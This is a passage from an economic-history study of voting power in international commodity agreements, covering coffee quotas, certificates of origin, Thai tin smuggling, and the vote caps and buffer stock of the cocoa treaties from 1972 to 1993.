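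The loop between votes and quotas made it hard to measure how voting power affected quotas. Large exporters would have had many votes and large quotas even if votes had no effect on quotas. Bates and Lien therefore estimated the links in both directions together, assuming that votes adjusted to exports after a year. They used two-stage least squares, which first predicts voting power from factors outside the loop and then compares the predicted values with quotas. A second statistical method gave almost the same estimates.

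Bates and Lien were more cautious about the Shapley value, which treats every coalition as equally likely. That assumption is doubtful for coffee because exporters usually negotiated in regional groups. *Political Power in the International Coffee Organization*, another of their papers, examined whether the measure suited the council. Their definition of a winning coalition also leaves out the rule against lone vetoes, so it may overstate the power of the largest members.

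### Who gained from the quotas

Arnold's figures allow a comparison of quotas with actual exports. Quotas were suspended in 1978/79 and in force in 1984/85. All figures in the table are percentages of the exporting members' total.

| Exporter | Exports, 1978/79 | Initial quota, 1980/81 | Initial quota, 1983/84 | Exports, 1984/85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 21.6 | 24.9 | 28.5 | 26.6 |
| Colombia | 18.2 | 16.7 | 15.1 | 14.0 |
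| Côte d'Ivoire | 7.1 | 6.0 | 7.2 | 6.2 |
| Indonesia | 6.0 | 5.3 | 4.2 | 7.3 |
| Guatemala | 4.0 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 4.5 |
| Costa Rica | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| India | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 1.9 |

Brazil's quota share was well above its share of exports in the year without quotas. Its votes may explain the increase, but so may its large stocks and the frost damage to its crops in the 1970s. Colombia had the second-largest vote, yet its share of the quota fell.

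Indonesia most resembles exporter G. In 1983/84 it had 4.2 per cent of the quota, but a year later it supplied 7.3 per cent of exports. The most likely explanation is that it sold the difference to countries outside the agreement, where quotas did not apply. Such sales weaken the loop if the vote formula counts exports to all destinations, as the 1994 treaty's does, because an exporter can then earn votes from coffee sold outside its quota.

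Once the council had settled the shares, they hardly changed. Arnold lists the initial quotas of 25 exporters for 1982/83 and 1983/84. Rounded to one decimal place, 24 exporters had the same percentage share in both years, and Angola's changed by 0.1 percentage points.

Igami (2015), in *Market Power in International Commodity Trade*, compared actual coffee prices from 1965 to 1989 with those in a model where each exporting country chose how much to sell without coordinating with the others. The paper estimates that the agreement raised the price 75 per cent above the model's level and transferred about 12 billion dollars a year from consumers to exporting countries. Both figures depend on how exporters would have behaved without quotas, which nobody could observe while the quotas were in force. The total for all exporters also gives little indication of how they divided the gain.

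Akiyama and Varangis (1989), in *Impact of the International Coffee Agreement's Export Quota System*, studied that division using a model of the world coffee market built at the World Bank. They found that the quotas helped some producing countries and hurt others. A high price does little for a country that has to store much of its crop, and a country with low costs and young trees might have earned more by selling more coffee at a lower price. The quota constrained such countries, and a council in which established exporters had most of the votes was unlikely to relax it.

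### Blocs of small exporters

At the 1962 conference each country had one vote, so small exporters had more influence in negotiating the treaty than they would have once it took effect. The organisers wanted only twelve or fourteen major traders on the committee that would negotiate quotas. Smaller producers objected that nobody else could represent them, and after more than a week of argument the conference settled on sixteen members. Thirteen Latin American producers worked through a federation, FEDECAME, which did not include Brazil or Colombia. African producers had their own organisation. Even so, Ethiopia, Guatemala, Honduras, Ecuador, Haiti, Nicaragua and India protested about their quotas at the end.

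African countries also secured the right to join the agreement as a single member. A group had to show that its members coordinated their coffee policy, and each remained responsible for the whole group's obligations. In return, the group could divide one quota among its members as their crops required. According to the United Nations (1968), the drafting group for the 1968 treaty consisted of OAMCAF, an organisation of French-speaking African producers, and three of the largest traders, Brazil, Colombia and the United States. OAMCAF's members, including Côte d'Ivoire, Cameroon and Madagascar, supplied about a tenth of exports by the agreement's members in 1984/85, more than any single country except Brazil and Colombia.

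Countries that joined as a group had fewer votes than they would have had separately. Under the 1994 treaty, which continued to recognise groups formed under the 1983 agreement, a group has the same number of basic votes as one country. Eight countries would have 40 basic votes if they joined separately, but five as a group. The other 35 would return to the pool of votes divided according to exports, and a group with a tenth of exports would recover three or four of them. The members were in effect giving up more than 30 votes for a shared quota and a common position. They could have voted together without forming a group and kept those votes, so the flexibility of the shared quota was probably the main attraction.

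Small members had more influence over extending the treaty, because an extension needed the support of a set share of members as well as a set share of votes. The International Coffee Organization's *Extension of the International Coffee Agreement 1976* (1981) records that the 1976 agreement required 58 per cent of the members and 70 per cent of the votes on each side. With the 75 members of the mid-1980s, any 32 countries could have blocked an extension, however little coffee they traded.

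### The United States on the importing side

In 1962 the United States could block a quota decision with the help of one other importer. It could also keep the treaty from taking effect, because the importing members had to account for at least 80 per cent of world imports and the United States alone accounted for more than half. The treaty provisionally entered into force on 1 July 1963, seven days after the American government notified the United Nations that it intended to ratify. The importing members had barely passed the 80 per cent threshold by then.

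American participation depended on Congress. The Senate approved the treaty by 69 votes to 20 in May 1963, after opponents had warned of higher coffee prices. To win support, the administration agreed that the law implementing the treaty would expire after about two years unless Congress renewed it. The government therefore periodically needed a majority there as well as its votes in the council.

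The country's coffee companies helped provide that majority. Krasner, in *Business Government Relations*, found that the agreement did not benefit the American coffee industry, yet some large roasters supported it, and Congress would not have approved it without their support. Arnold partly explains their position by noting that roasters said the quotas made supplies and prices more predictable, although he thought they could have managed those risks in the futures market. Most coffee drinkers probably did not know the agreement existed. Both the administration in 1963 and Arnold in 1987 treated it mainly as a way to support friendly governments in Latin America.

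By the mid-1980s the United States had lost much of its voting power in the council. It bought 31.5 per cent of importing members' coffee in 1984/85. If each of the 25 importing members had five basic votes, as in the 1962 and 1994 treaties, that share would have given the United States about 281 votes, 53 short of the number needed to block a two-thirds decision. West Germany, France, Italy or Japan could each have supplied the missing votes, but the Netherlands, the next largest importer, could not.

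### The end of quotas, July 1989

After quotas lapsed in the early 1970s, members argued about whether Brazil, whose crops were more exposed to frost, should have a smaller share. Arnold blamed that argument for delaying the return of quotas, although prices were also too high for much of the decade to need them. Quotas resumed in late 1980, and the market price mostly stayed between $1.20 and $1.50 a pound until November 1985. A drought in Brazil then drove the price up, and quotas were suspended in February 1986. The argument over shares resumed, and quotas did not return until October 1987.

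The 1983 agreement was due to expire at the end of September 1989, so the council had to agree on new terms or let the quotas lapse. Demand had shifted towards mild arabica coffee. Mexico and the Central American countries, which grew it, wanted a larger share of the quota. The United States supported them, though in 1962 its delegation had tried to stay out of the division among exporters. It also objected to the low prices at which members sold coffee to countries outside the agreement. Brazil would not accept a smaller share.

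Arnold's trade figures for 1984/85 give a rough idea of how votes were divided among exporters, if the 1962 limit of 150 basic votes a side still applied. With 50 exporting members, each would have had three basic votes. Brazil would have had about 229 votes in total and needed another 105 to block a change in shares. Colombia alone, with about 122, could have provided them, as could several African producers together. The eleven countries classed as growers of "other milds", which included Mexico and the Central Americans, would together have had about 249 votes, short of the 334 needed to block a proposal and far below the 667 needed to pass one.

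Among the importers, the United States and either Japan or one large European buyer could together have refused to renew the old quota shares. A plan was therefore likely to fail among the exporters if it cut Brazil's share, and among the importers if it did not.

In 1962 a failure to agree would have left in force the existing basic quotas, which favoured Brazil, but when members failed to agree in 1989, the council suspended quotas in July. Exporters were then free to sell the coffee they had stored in their warehouses. The International Coffee Organization's average price fell from about 1.16 dollars a pound in 1988 to about 72 cents in 1990. Igami attributes four fifths of the price decline after 1989 to the end of the agreement's quotas. The drop in price between 1988 and 1990 was large enough to affect the whole economy of Colombia, which had earned 51 per cent of its reported foreign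 exchange from coffee in 1985, according to Foli's *International Coffee Agreements and the Elusive Goal of Price Stability*.

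## Proving exports: certificates of origin and disputed statistics

The coffee agreements could enforce export quotas only by counting exports, and under the later agreements those exports also determined votes. The International Coffee Organization therefore used documents to track each shipment from the exporting port to the importing port. Tin producers faced a similar problem because miners and traders smuggled ore to avoid taxes and export controls. Most people who cheated were trying to sell more or pay less. There is little evidence that anyone falsified figures to gain votes, although ordinary choices about how to measure trade did change the distribution of votes.

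### One parcel of coffee

The 1962 treaty required certificates of origin, but importing governments also needed laws to enforce them. In 1965 the American government was still asking Congress for the power to refuse members' coffee that arrived without a certificate. According to a Senate Finance Committee report that year, the certificates would give the organisation "a statistical check on exports" and help it detect quota violations.

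The organisation's executive board approved new rules in July 1978, to apply whenever quotas were in effect. The Council of the European Communities made them binding in the Community's member states through *Council Regulation (EEC) No 2436/79* (1979). A hypothetical shipment shows how the rules worked. Exporter G from the previous section, with its original quota of 2.4 million bags a year, sells 250 bags to a roaster in Hamburg. At 60 kilograms a bag, the shipment weighs 15,000 kilograms.

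1. **Stamps.** Before each half-year, the organisation deposits coffee export stamps with a bank in G. The stamps come in denominations from 25 to 300,000 kilograms and carry codes for the country and the year. G's quota equals 144 million kilograms, so the bank receives stamps for 72 million, plus a reserve. It releases about 36 million each quarter, on the organisation's instructions. The bank must be independent of G's coffee authority and of the agency that issues certificates.
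2. **Marks.** The exporter prints the same identification number on all 250 bags. The number 27/1/17, for example, means the seventeenth parcel that year from exporter 1 in country 27.
3. **Certificate.** G's certifying agency fills in Form O, the certificate for coffee going to another member. It sticks stamps worth 15,000 kilograms on the back and cancels them so that nobody can use them again. Customs officers sign and stamp the form when they are satisfied that the coffee is about to leave.
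4. **Two documents.** The original goes to the exporter, to accompany the shipping documents. Within 21 days of shipment, G sends a green copy to the organisation in London, with a copy of the bill of lading, the carrier's receipt for the cargo.
5. **Arrival.** German customs officers compare the certificate with the coffee, keep the original and record the import on it. They must refuse coffee that has no valid certificate.
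6. **Return.** Germany sends the original to London within 30 days of the end of the month. The organisation can now compare a document from the exporting country with one from the importing country.

After this shipment, G has enough stamps left to cover 35,985,000 kilograms for the quarter. Every month it reports the stamps it has used, and after the end of the year it returns any unused ones. An independent auditor checks the organisation's stamp accounts. If G submits its documents late, the organisation's executive director can withhold a tenth of its stamps for the next quarter, which would cover 60,000 bags, until it complies.

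G's government could still publish whatever export figures it liked, but it could not easily get more coffee into a member country than its stamps covered, because a foreign customs service also had to handle the certificate.

### Coffee that avoided the quota

Coffee exported to countries outside the agreement had a different certificate, Form X, which needed no stamps because these sales did not count against the quota. Exporters often charged non-members less, so traders could profit by buying coffee in a non-member country and bringing it into a member country. The trade called coffee moved this way "tourist coffee".

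Exporters had to print "NON-MEMBER" in bold red letters on bags of coffee bound for non-member countries. The original of Form X never travelled with the coffee, and no member could accept it as an import document. But every document for these shipments came from the exporting country, so the organisation had no independent evidence of where the coffee went. Form X had a section for verifying these exports, but the rules reserved it for checks that members might introduce later.

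A trader could also rebag the coffee. Customs officers could admit bags without identification marks if the certificate and other documents satisfied them. The trader still needed a certificate, and the rules guarded against several ways of getting one.

| Possible fraud | Safeguard |
|---|---|
| Forging a certificate, or using one twice | The organisation compares originals with copies; customs keeps the original |
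| Sending certified coffee to a non-member and using its certificate for cheaper coffee | The holder must surrender the certificate and gets no replacement |
| Reporting a certificate lost and then using it | The organisation cancels it, informs all members and checks for later use |
| Splitting a shipment and obtaining certificates for more coffee than it contained | The new certificates cannot exceed the weight on the old one |
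| Passing the coffee off as a non-member's crop | Each importing member has an annual limit on non-member coffee |

Smuggling between neighbouring producers was harder to detect. If G had more coffee than its quota allowed and its neighbour H had less than its own quota, G's coffee could cross the border and leave with a genuine certificate from H. The two documents would then match, although both named the wrong origin. The rules forbade an exporting member to certify foreign coffee for re-export until it had proved that the coffee entered legally, but they did not stop anyone from declaring G's coffee as H's own crop. The executive director could ask for port and customs records and contracts, which might reveal exports larger than H's harvest.

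The effect on votes would have been small. Suppose smugglers moved 400,000 bags a year from G to H, or 1 per cent of a 40-million-bag trade. Under the previous section's formula, with 850 proportional votes and a four-year average, H would gain about two votes after one year and eight or nine after four. At 1.20 dollars a pound, the smuggled coffee would be worth more than 60 million dollars a year.

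The certificate rules are better evidence of how people could cheat than of how much coffee they diverted. Diverted coffee appears in the statistics as an ordinary sale to a non-member or as another country's crop. Indonesia, for example, probably sold a great deal of coffee to non-members in 1984/85, but export figures do not record how much of it later reached member countries.

Members continued to tighten the controls. A new version of the rules, adopted by the Council of the European Communities (1987), had separate sections on exporters' responsibilities and the return of unused stamps. In the United States, a bill before the Senate Finance Committee in 1983 proposed to renew the president's power to keep out coffee not covered by a quota. The statute for the 1983 agreement, which Justia reproduces, gave the president that power until October 1989 and also allowed limits on coffee from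 non-members.

### Tin smuggled past export controls

Thai miners had a reason to smuggle tin even when the tin council was not restricting exports. The government banned exports of tin ore and concentrates after a foreign-controlled smelter opened on Phuket in 1965. According to countrystudies.us, the smelter deducted a royalty from the price it paid, and sellers could avoid the royalty and business taxes by smuggling. At first, most of the smuggled tin went to Penang in Malaysia. After the Malaysian authorities largely stopped this trade, it moved to Singapore, which was not a member of the tin council.

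Export controls gave smugglers a second reason to smuggle, because tin that miners could not export legally could still be sold in Singapore. *Tin Availability-Market Economy Countries*, a US Bureau of Mines circular by Bleiwas, Sabin and Peterson, reports that the Sixth International Tin Agreement cut exports by 36 per cent at first and later by 39.6 per cent.

There are two estimates of the amount involved. Countrystudies.us puts Thailand's real output in the 1980s at least 10 per cent above the official figure, which would mean a gap of at least 2,000 tonnes in 1983. Bleiwas and colleagues list tin of "unspecified origin" in their table of mine production, and describe the minor sources of world supply as mostly smuggled tin. All figures below except the percentages are in tonnes, and exclude the Soviet Union, China and other centrally planned economies.

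| | 1980 | 1981 | 1982 | 1983 | 1984 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand, reported | 33,685 | 31,474 | 26,207 | 19,942 | 20,000 |
| Six producing members, including Thailand | 144,932 | 145,226 | 129,816 | 101,821 | 97,460 |
| Unspecified origin | 7,000 | 6,000 | 10,000 | 16,600 | 13,000 |
| Unspecified origin, share of all production | 3.5% | 2.9% | 5.2% | 9.6% | 7.7% |

Between 1981 and 1983, the reported output of the Sixth Agreement's six producing members fell by about 43,400 tonnes, while tin of unspecified origin rose by 10,600 tonnes. If all the additional tin came from these six, smuggling offset about a quarter of their reported cut. But some of it may have come from elsewhere. Brazil, which was not a member, also had trouble with smuggling and hijacked shipments.

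The figures for unspecified origin are rounded estimates, presumably of tin that reached buyers without a record of the country that mined it. Smelter output does not confirm them, because in 1983 smelters in the countries covered produced 156,253 tonnes of metal, almost exactly the mine output with a recorded origin. The estimated 16,600 tonnes of unspecified origin may have gone into stocks or to smelters elsewhere, or the estimate may be too high. Singapore smelted only 1,800 tonnes that year. Some of the tin may have gone to the Soviet Union, which, according to the circular, bought tin from Singapore that had probably been smuggled.

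The two estimates are consistent, since one is a minimum for Thailand and the other covers every source, but they leave the amount of smuggled Thai tin very uncertain.

Producers' votes depended on their recorded output, so smuggling reduced Thailand's share of the votes. In July 1983 Thailand held 216 of the producers' 1,000 votes. If its recorded output had been 10 per cent higher and the other producers' unchanged, it would have held about 232. The extra 16 votes would not have changed which groups of producers could form a simple majority. Larger under-reporting could have mattered more, but the Thai government was also losing tax revenue, so it had little reason to encourage the false figures.

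### Honest differences between records

Exporters' and importers' figures can differ even when nobody has cheated. Coffee that leaves port in late September may arrive in October, after the new coffee year has begun. Under the 1978 rules, a certificate issued in January remained valid until the end of December, so some shipments took a long time to appear in import statistics.

Export and import figures also differed because of warehousing. An exporter might record a sale to the Netherlands while the coffee sat in a customs warehouse in Rotterdam. Under the organisation's definitions, the coffee was not an import until customs had cleared it for processing or consumption. If the owner sent it on to Germany first, the Dutch figures would show no import.

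Weights also vary, and customs officers could accept a parcel up to 1 per cent heavier than its certificate stated, as long as it did not contain more bags. On a trade of 40 million bags, 1 per cent is 400,000 bags, as much as in the smuggling example. A small gap between export and import totals is therefore weak evidence of fraud.

Certificates helped explain such gaps even when there were no quotas to enforce. The Commission of the European Communities' *Proposal for a Council Regulation (EEC)* (1976) recommended using them while quotas were not in effect, so that the organisation could compile reliable export statistics. The International Coffee Organization's *Rules on Statistics* still called for a certificate or equivalent document for every export under the 2007 agreement, long after quotas had ended.

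### Choices of method

Members who agree on the tonnage shipped can still disagree about how to count it. Statisticians multiply the weight of a processed product by a conversion factor to find how much raw material it represents. Under the 1978 coffee rules, the factor was 1.19 for roasted coffee and 3 for soluble (instant) coffee, so a tonne of soluble coffee used up three tonnes of an exporter's quota.

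An exporter of instant coffee would want a low conversion factor for its quota, because each tonne would then need fewer stamps, but a high one for its votes if votes depended on exports. If the same factor applied to both, any change that helped the exporter on one would hurt it on the other. This conflict disappeared when quotas ended.

UNCTAD's 2026 cocoa text sets the factors at 1.33 for cocoa butter, 1.18 for powder and cake, and 1.25 for paste and nibs. These fit together. A tonne of beans makes about 0.8 tonnes of paste, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. If a factory presses the paste into 0.37 tonnes of butter and 0.43 tonnes of powder, the factors convert the two products back into the original tonne:

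**0.37 × 1.33 + 0.43 × 1.18 = 1.00**

A country that exports cocoa butter but consumes the powder gets credit for only about half of the beans. The council must revise the conversion factors at least every three years, and a revision can change votes. In a category of 20 exporting members, for example, one member might account for 10 per cent of exports, all in butter, while the others export no butter. Raising the butter factor from 1.33 to 1.40 would then give that member about four more votes.

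Gross and net figures can differ much more. The cocoa treaty counts an importer's net imports of beans but its gross imports of products, so selling butter or powder abroad does not reduce its votes. Suppose an importer buys 100,000 tonnes of beans and re-exports 20,000. It also buys cocoa products equivalent to 50,000 tonnes of beans and sells the equivalent of 60,000. Its total under the treaty is 130,000 tonnes. If both figures were net, the total would be only 70,000, and it would have far fewer votes. The rule favours countries that process cocoa for others. It also means the same cocoa can count twice, once when a country imports the beans and again when another imports the butter.

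The next table sets the effect of each kind of dispute on quotas against its effect on votes.

| Cause of dispute | Effect on quotas | Effect on votes |
|---|---|---|
| False origin or smuggling | Goods escaped export limits | Probably small; no clear case of a changed decision |
| Differences between export and import records | Could complicate the count | Little evidence of any change |
| Base years for coffee in 1962 | Helped to set basic quotas | Changed votes, which depended on basic quotas |
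| Estimated imports for Soviet tin | None, because the Soviet Union joined as a consumer | Reduced Soviet votes |
| Conversion factors | Determined how much quota processed coffee used | Can change votes; evidence of disputes is thin |

The clearest changes in votes, for coffee in 1962 and for Soviet tin, came from methods that members had openly agreed on. There is little evidence of disputes over votes, and the examples above suggest why. A larger quota let a member sell more immediately, but a few more votes rarely created a majority. Where contributions depended on votes, a member that gained votes also had to pay more.

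### Disputed data under the 2026 cocoa agreement

Cocoa no longer has export quotas, so trade statistics mainly affect votes and contributions. Under the new treaty, votes depend on figures for the three most recent cocoa years in the latest issue of the organisation's quarterly statistical bulletin. This avoids some arguments because members do not have to choose among competing national figures.

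If a member fails to supply data, the council must ask for an explanation and may offer help. The clause on statistics has no automatic penalty comparable to withholding coffee stamps.

When this approach fails, article 10(4) lets the council choose "a different statistical basis for the calculation of votes" for either category. The treaty does not name a substitute, but the council could, for example, use importers' records for an exporter whose customs data had become unreliable, or use a different set of years.

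When members cannot reach consensus, the treaty's usual two-thirds rule applies to any change in the basis for exporters' votes. Importers can therefore block a change even though it would not affect their own total number of votes. They may be more impartial than the exporters, who would be voting on their own shares. A large exporter could also block a change that would reduce its influence.

Article 48(4) covers an exporting member that suffers what the council recognises as force majeure, an event beyond the member's control such as a war or natural disaster. For that year and the next three, the member's votes depend on the "effective volume" of its exports instead of the usual average. "Effective volume" most naturally means each year's actual exports. The table applies this reading to a country that normally exports 100,000 tonnes but exports only 40,000 in the year of a disaster.

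| Year | Actual exports (tonnes) | Usual basis: previous three years | Special basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster | 40,000 | 100,000 | 40,000 |
| One year later | 100,000 | 80,000 | 100,000 |
| Two years later | 100,000 | 80,000 | 100,000 |
| Three years later | 100,000 | 80,000 | 100,000 |

On this reading, the country loses votes immediately but regains them as soon as its exports recover. Under the usual rule, it would keep its votes in the disaster year and then have fewer for three years. The wording could also mean that the disaster year's figure is used for all four years, which would keep the country's votes low throughout.

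A member hit by a disaster may welcome a loss of votes, because its contribution depends on how many it holds. The treaty forbids the council to waive a member's contribution. But the council approves each budget during the preceding year, using the votes members hold at that time, so having fewer votes in the disaster year reduces the member's contribution for the next.

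## Cocoa, 1972 to 1993: vote limits and members barred from some votes

In 1972, the governments that negotiated the first cocoa agreement capped each country at 300 votes. Brazil and the United States had rejected the same cap at the 1962 coffee conference because they wanted to be able to block decisions. The cocoa agreement also barred some exporters from voting on export quotas and the buffer stock. A British minister told Parliament that the treaty followed "many years of international effort" and would run for three years at first (Hansard, 1972).

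### Four versions of the formula

Under the United Nations' *International Cocoa Agreement, 1972* (1973), exporters as a group had 1,000 votes, and so did importers. The members on each side shared 100 of these equally and divided the other 900 by quota or trade. The first tin and coffee treaties normally gave every member five basic votes, but a cocoa member's equal share depended on how many members were on its side. An exporter's equal share would have been ten votes if there were ten exporters and four if there were 25.

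Three more treaties followed, in 1975, 1980 and 1986. The texts of the first two are in the United Nations' *International Cocoa Agreement, 1975* (1976) and *International Cocoa Agreement, 1980* (1981). The text of the third is in Tractatenblad's *Internationale Cacao-overeenkomst, 1986* (1987), part of the Dutch treaty series.

| Treaty | In force from | Basis of exporters' proportional votes | Basis of importers' proportional votes | Cap |
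|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | June 1973 | Basic quotas, from the best harvest since 1964/65 | Average imports, usually 1969–1971 | 300 |
| 1975 | October 1976 | Basic quotas, from average production over five years | Imports listed in an annex | 300 |
| 1980 | August 1981 | Average gross exports over four years | Average imports over three years | 300 |
| 1986 | January 1987 | Average net exports over three years | Average imports over three years | 400 |

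The 1986 treaty also gave each exporter five basic votes in place of an equal share of 100. Importers kept the older rule.

The 1972 method favoured countries that had one very good year. It allowed only one revision, before the second year of quotas. In that revision, a country listed at 100,000 tonnes kept that figure if its best harvest in the last three years was 80,000 tonnes, but its figure fell to 79,000 if its best harvest was 79,000. A government near this threshold therefore had good reason to argue about its crop statistics. The 1975 treaty removed the threshold by using a five-year average.

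Basing quotas and votes on production also avoided the loop between the two that held back growing coffee exporters. Under the 1975 rules, a cocoa country that harvested more gained quota and votes even if it could not yet export the extra crop. But harvests are harder to verify than exports.

The 1980 treaty based votes on exports and no longer used export quotas, so the loop did not return. The treaty counted gross exports, which favoured countries that processed imported beans. For example, a country that exported 50,000 tonnes of its own beans, plus butter and powder made from 20,000 tonnes of imported beans, counted as exporting 70,000 tonnes under the 1980 treaty but 50,000 under the 1986 rule.

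### Ghana and the cap of 300

Ghana held 36.7 per cent of the basic quotas in 1972, which would have come to 330 of the 900 proportional votes. That exceeded the cap even before adding its share of the votes divided equally among members. The table assumes 25 exporting members, nine with basic quotas and sixteen without.

| Exporter | Share of basic quotas | Votes without a cap | Votes with the cap |
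|---|---|---|---|
| Ghana | 36.7% | 334 | 300 |
| Nigeria | 19.5% | 180 | 189 |
| Côte d'Ivoire | 14.2% | 132 | 139 |
| Brazil | 12.7% | 118 | 125 |
| Cameroon | 8.0% | 76 | 80 |
| Four smaller quota holders | 8.9% | 96 | 101 |
| Sixteen exporters without quotas | 0% | 64 | 66 |

The cap stopped Ghana from blocking a two-thirds decision alone, since without it Ghana would have had exactly the 334 votes needed. Ghana now needed one partner, and Nigeria, Côte d'Ivoire, Brazil or Cameroon would each have been enough. Most of the votes Ghana lost to the cap went to other large exporters. Nigeria gained about ten, while the sixteen countries without quotas gained two in total.

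Ghana's share of cocoa quotas was smaller than Brazil's share of coffee quotas, which was 39.5 per cent, but coffee's limit of 400 votes was too high to reduce Brazil's vote. Cocoa quotas were more concentrated among the top three exporters, which held 70 per cent of the basic quotas, compared with 58 per cent for coffee in 1962. A few governments could therefore settle most questions on the exporting side. The cocoa treaties provided one check on this, because a two-thirds decision also needed the support of at least half the members present and voting.

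No importer came near the cap. The United States would have had about 230 votes if it and all the other listed importers had joined. Without the United States, West Germany would have had about 146, the Netherlands 124, the United Kingdom 118 and the Soviet Union 112. Any three of these four could have blocked a two-thirds decision, but no two could. The European Economic Community could cast its members' votes together on matters within its powers, so a cap on each country did little to limit the Community.

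An exporter could also get round the cap by voting on behalf of another exporter, if authorised to do so, because the treaties did not count those votes towards the limit. From 1980, it had to cast them as the other exporter instructed.

The higher cap of 1986 helped large exporters less than it seems. With 20 exporting members, an exporter would have needed 33 per cent of the trade to reach the old cap of 300 votes and 44 per cent to reach the new cap of 400. The cocoa treaties, like the coffee agreements, also prevented a member from vetoing a decision alone, so an exporter with 400 votes still needed a partner to block one. Any other exporter could be that partner, whereas an exporter with 300 votes had needed partners with at least 34 votes in total.

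### Exporters that could not vote on the buffer stock

Most cocoa is a bulk crop, but some countries grow "fine or flavour" cocoa, which buyers value for its taste and colour. The 1972 treaty listed fourteen exporters that produced only this kind, including Ecuador, Indonesia, Venezuela, Jamaica and Madagascar. Their cocoa was exempt from export quotas and from the levy that paid for the buffer stock. In return, they could not vote on setting or adjusting quotas, or on running the buffer stock. They could still vote on other matters, such as the budget. The 1980 and 1986 treaties also barred such exporters from voting on the buffer stock.

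The rule stopped countries from voting for restrictions that only others would have to obey, but it applied unevenly. Fine cocoa, which was exempt from export quotas, made up 75 per cent of production in Papua New Guinea, then under Australian administration. The territory could still vote on quotas because it also grew some bulk cocoa. Importers did not have to obey export quotas either, yet they had half the votes on them.

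The treaties also left unclear whether the bar applied to votes on the price range. The bar covered "the administration and operation of the buffer stock" and did not mention the range. A bulk exporter could argue that it applied, because a higher minimum price would oblige the buffer stock manager to buy more cocoa. A fine-cocoa exporter could reply that the treaty dealt with prices in a separate article.

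The bar removed few votes at first. Fine-cocoa exporters had no basic quotas, so under the 1972 and 1975 treaties they held little more than their share of the 100 equal votes. In the 25-member example, ten such countries would together have had about 41 votes. The bar became more important in 1986, when all exporters began to receive votes for their exports. With 20 exporting members, a fine-cocoa exporter with 5 per cent of the trade would have had 50 votes it could not use in decisions on the buffer stock.

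Countries growing less than 10,000 tonnes of bulk cocoa a year had no basic quotas and therefore no proportional votes, but they could export all they grew and vote on everything. The Gesetzblatt (1977), East Germany's official gazette, reproduces the 1975 list of these countries. Malaysia's output had reached 10,000 tonnes in 1973/74. If the council gave Malaysia a basic quota, it would gain about six votes and have to accept a limit on its exports.

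### Automatic intervention

The 1972 treaty set a minimum price of 23 US cents a pound and a maximum of 32. Within that range, the council and its buffer stock manager acted according to the average market price over several weeks.

| Market price (cents a pound) | Action |
|---|---|
| 23 to 24 | Exports limited to 90 per cent of annual quotas |
| 24 to 26 | Exports limited to 95 per cent |
| 26 to 27.5 | Exports limited to 100 per cent |
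| 27.5 to 29 | Exports limited to 105 per cent |
| Above 29 | Quotas suspended |
| 31 | Manager begins to sell |
| 32 | Manager must sell |

When quotas fell, the manager had to buy the cocoa that exporters could no longer ship. The council could override most of these steps, but only with two thirds of the votes on each side. Intervention went ahead without a vote, so votes mainly served to stop or change it. The 1975 treaty raised the range to 39–55 cents and kept a similar system.

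The buffer stock could hold up to 250,000 tonnes. Each exporter had a share of that capacity equal to its share of basic quotas, which gave Ghana almost 92,000 tonnes. In 1972, a country's basic quota determined its annual exports, most of its votes and how much cocoa it could sell to the buffer stock manager on normal terms.

A levy of one cent a pound, or about 22 dollars a tonne, paid for the stock. Members collected it once, when a member first exported the cocoa or, if it came from a non-member, when a member first imported it. The levy would raise about 22 million dollars a year on a million tonnes.

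The levy was enough for the original plan, under which the manager would pay exporters only ten cents a pound on delivery and the rest after selling the cocoa. Filling the stock would cost about 55 million dollars at first, or two and a half years of levy revenue. With higher prices, buying 250,000 tonnes at the 1975 minimum would have cost about 215 million dollars, nearly ten years' revenue at the same rate.

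### The money runs out, then the space

Cocoa traded above the agreed range for most of the 1970s, so the manager had no reason to buy and the levy money accumulated. The 1980 agreement took effect without Côte d'Ivoire or the United States, and by then prices had fallen. Its target range was roughly 1.10 to 1.50 dollars a pound. The manager bought about 100,000 tonnes and had spent almost all the money by early 1982, but the market price kept falling. At a dollar a pound, 100,000 tonnes costs 220 million dollars, which equals ten years of a levy of one cent a pound on a million tonnes a year.

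The 1972 treaty let the council borrow for the buffer stock if two thirds of the votes on each side approved, and it freed individual members from responsibility for the loans. The 1986 treaty, which governments concluded the year after the tin council ran out of money, removed the council's general capacity to borrow and required it to state this limit in its contracts.

The new agreement set prices in special drawing rights (SDRs), the International Monetary Fund's unit of account, with an initial floor of 1,600 SDRs a tonne. The manager started buying again in 1987. In January 1988 the floor fell by 115 SDRs, and within weeks the stock reached its limit of 250,000 tonnes. Importers wanted further cuts, but exporters resisted. Several exporting members, including Côte d'Ivoire, also fell behind on the levy.

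The treaties penalized unpaid budget contributions more heavily than unpaid levies. Under the 1972 rules, a member that was about seven months late with its share of the administrative budget lost its votes until it paid. The article on the levy had no such penalty, so the council would have had to treat non-payment as a breach and decide how to respond.

In 1990 members extended the agreement without its economic clauses. It expired on 30 September 1993, according to the Kingdom of the Netherlands' *International Cocoa Agreement, 1986*. The United Nations' *Preparation of a Successor Agreement to the International Cocoa Agreement, 1986* (1993) records that governments were still drafting a replacement that July, in the fifth part of a conference that began in 1992.

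### Whether different votes would have broken the deadlock

Under the 1986 treaty, every council decision needed at least a majority among exporters and a majority among importers. Suppose all the importers supported a lower floor price, as did exporters holding 200 of the exporters' 1,000 votes. The next table compares four possible rules.

| Voting rule | Support for the cut | Result |
|---|---|---|
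| Two thirds on each side | 20% of exporters' votes, 100% of importers' | Fails |
| Simple majority on each side | 20% of exporters' votes, 100% of importers' | Fails |
| Two thirds of all votes | 60% | Fails |
| Simple majority of all votes | 60% | Passes |

The council could have broken its deadlock only under the last rule, by overruling most of the exporters. Those exporters would still have disagreed, and could have withheld more of the levy or left the agreement.

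Dividing the exporters' votes differently would have mattered only if the exporters disagreed with each other. Because of the rule against lone vetoes, at least two exporters must have been willing to refuse agreement, unless many others abstained. The treaty rules cannot show how many refused.

A lower floor price would not have saved the buffer stock either. The warehouses were full, so the manager could have avoided further purchases only if the floor fell below the market price, and a floor that low would no longer have helped growers.

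The rules had more influence over what happened while members disagreed. Under the 1972 treaty, if the manager expected to run short of money, the council could suspend purchases only with two thirds of the votes on each side. Exporters with 334 votes could therefore have kept the manager obliged to buy cocoa he could not pay for. If the treaty had instead required a two-thirds vote to continue buying, importers with 334 votes could have stopped the purchases, even with every member's votes unchanged.

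## Tropical timber since 1983: votes for standing forest

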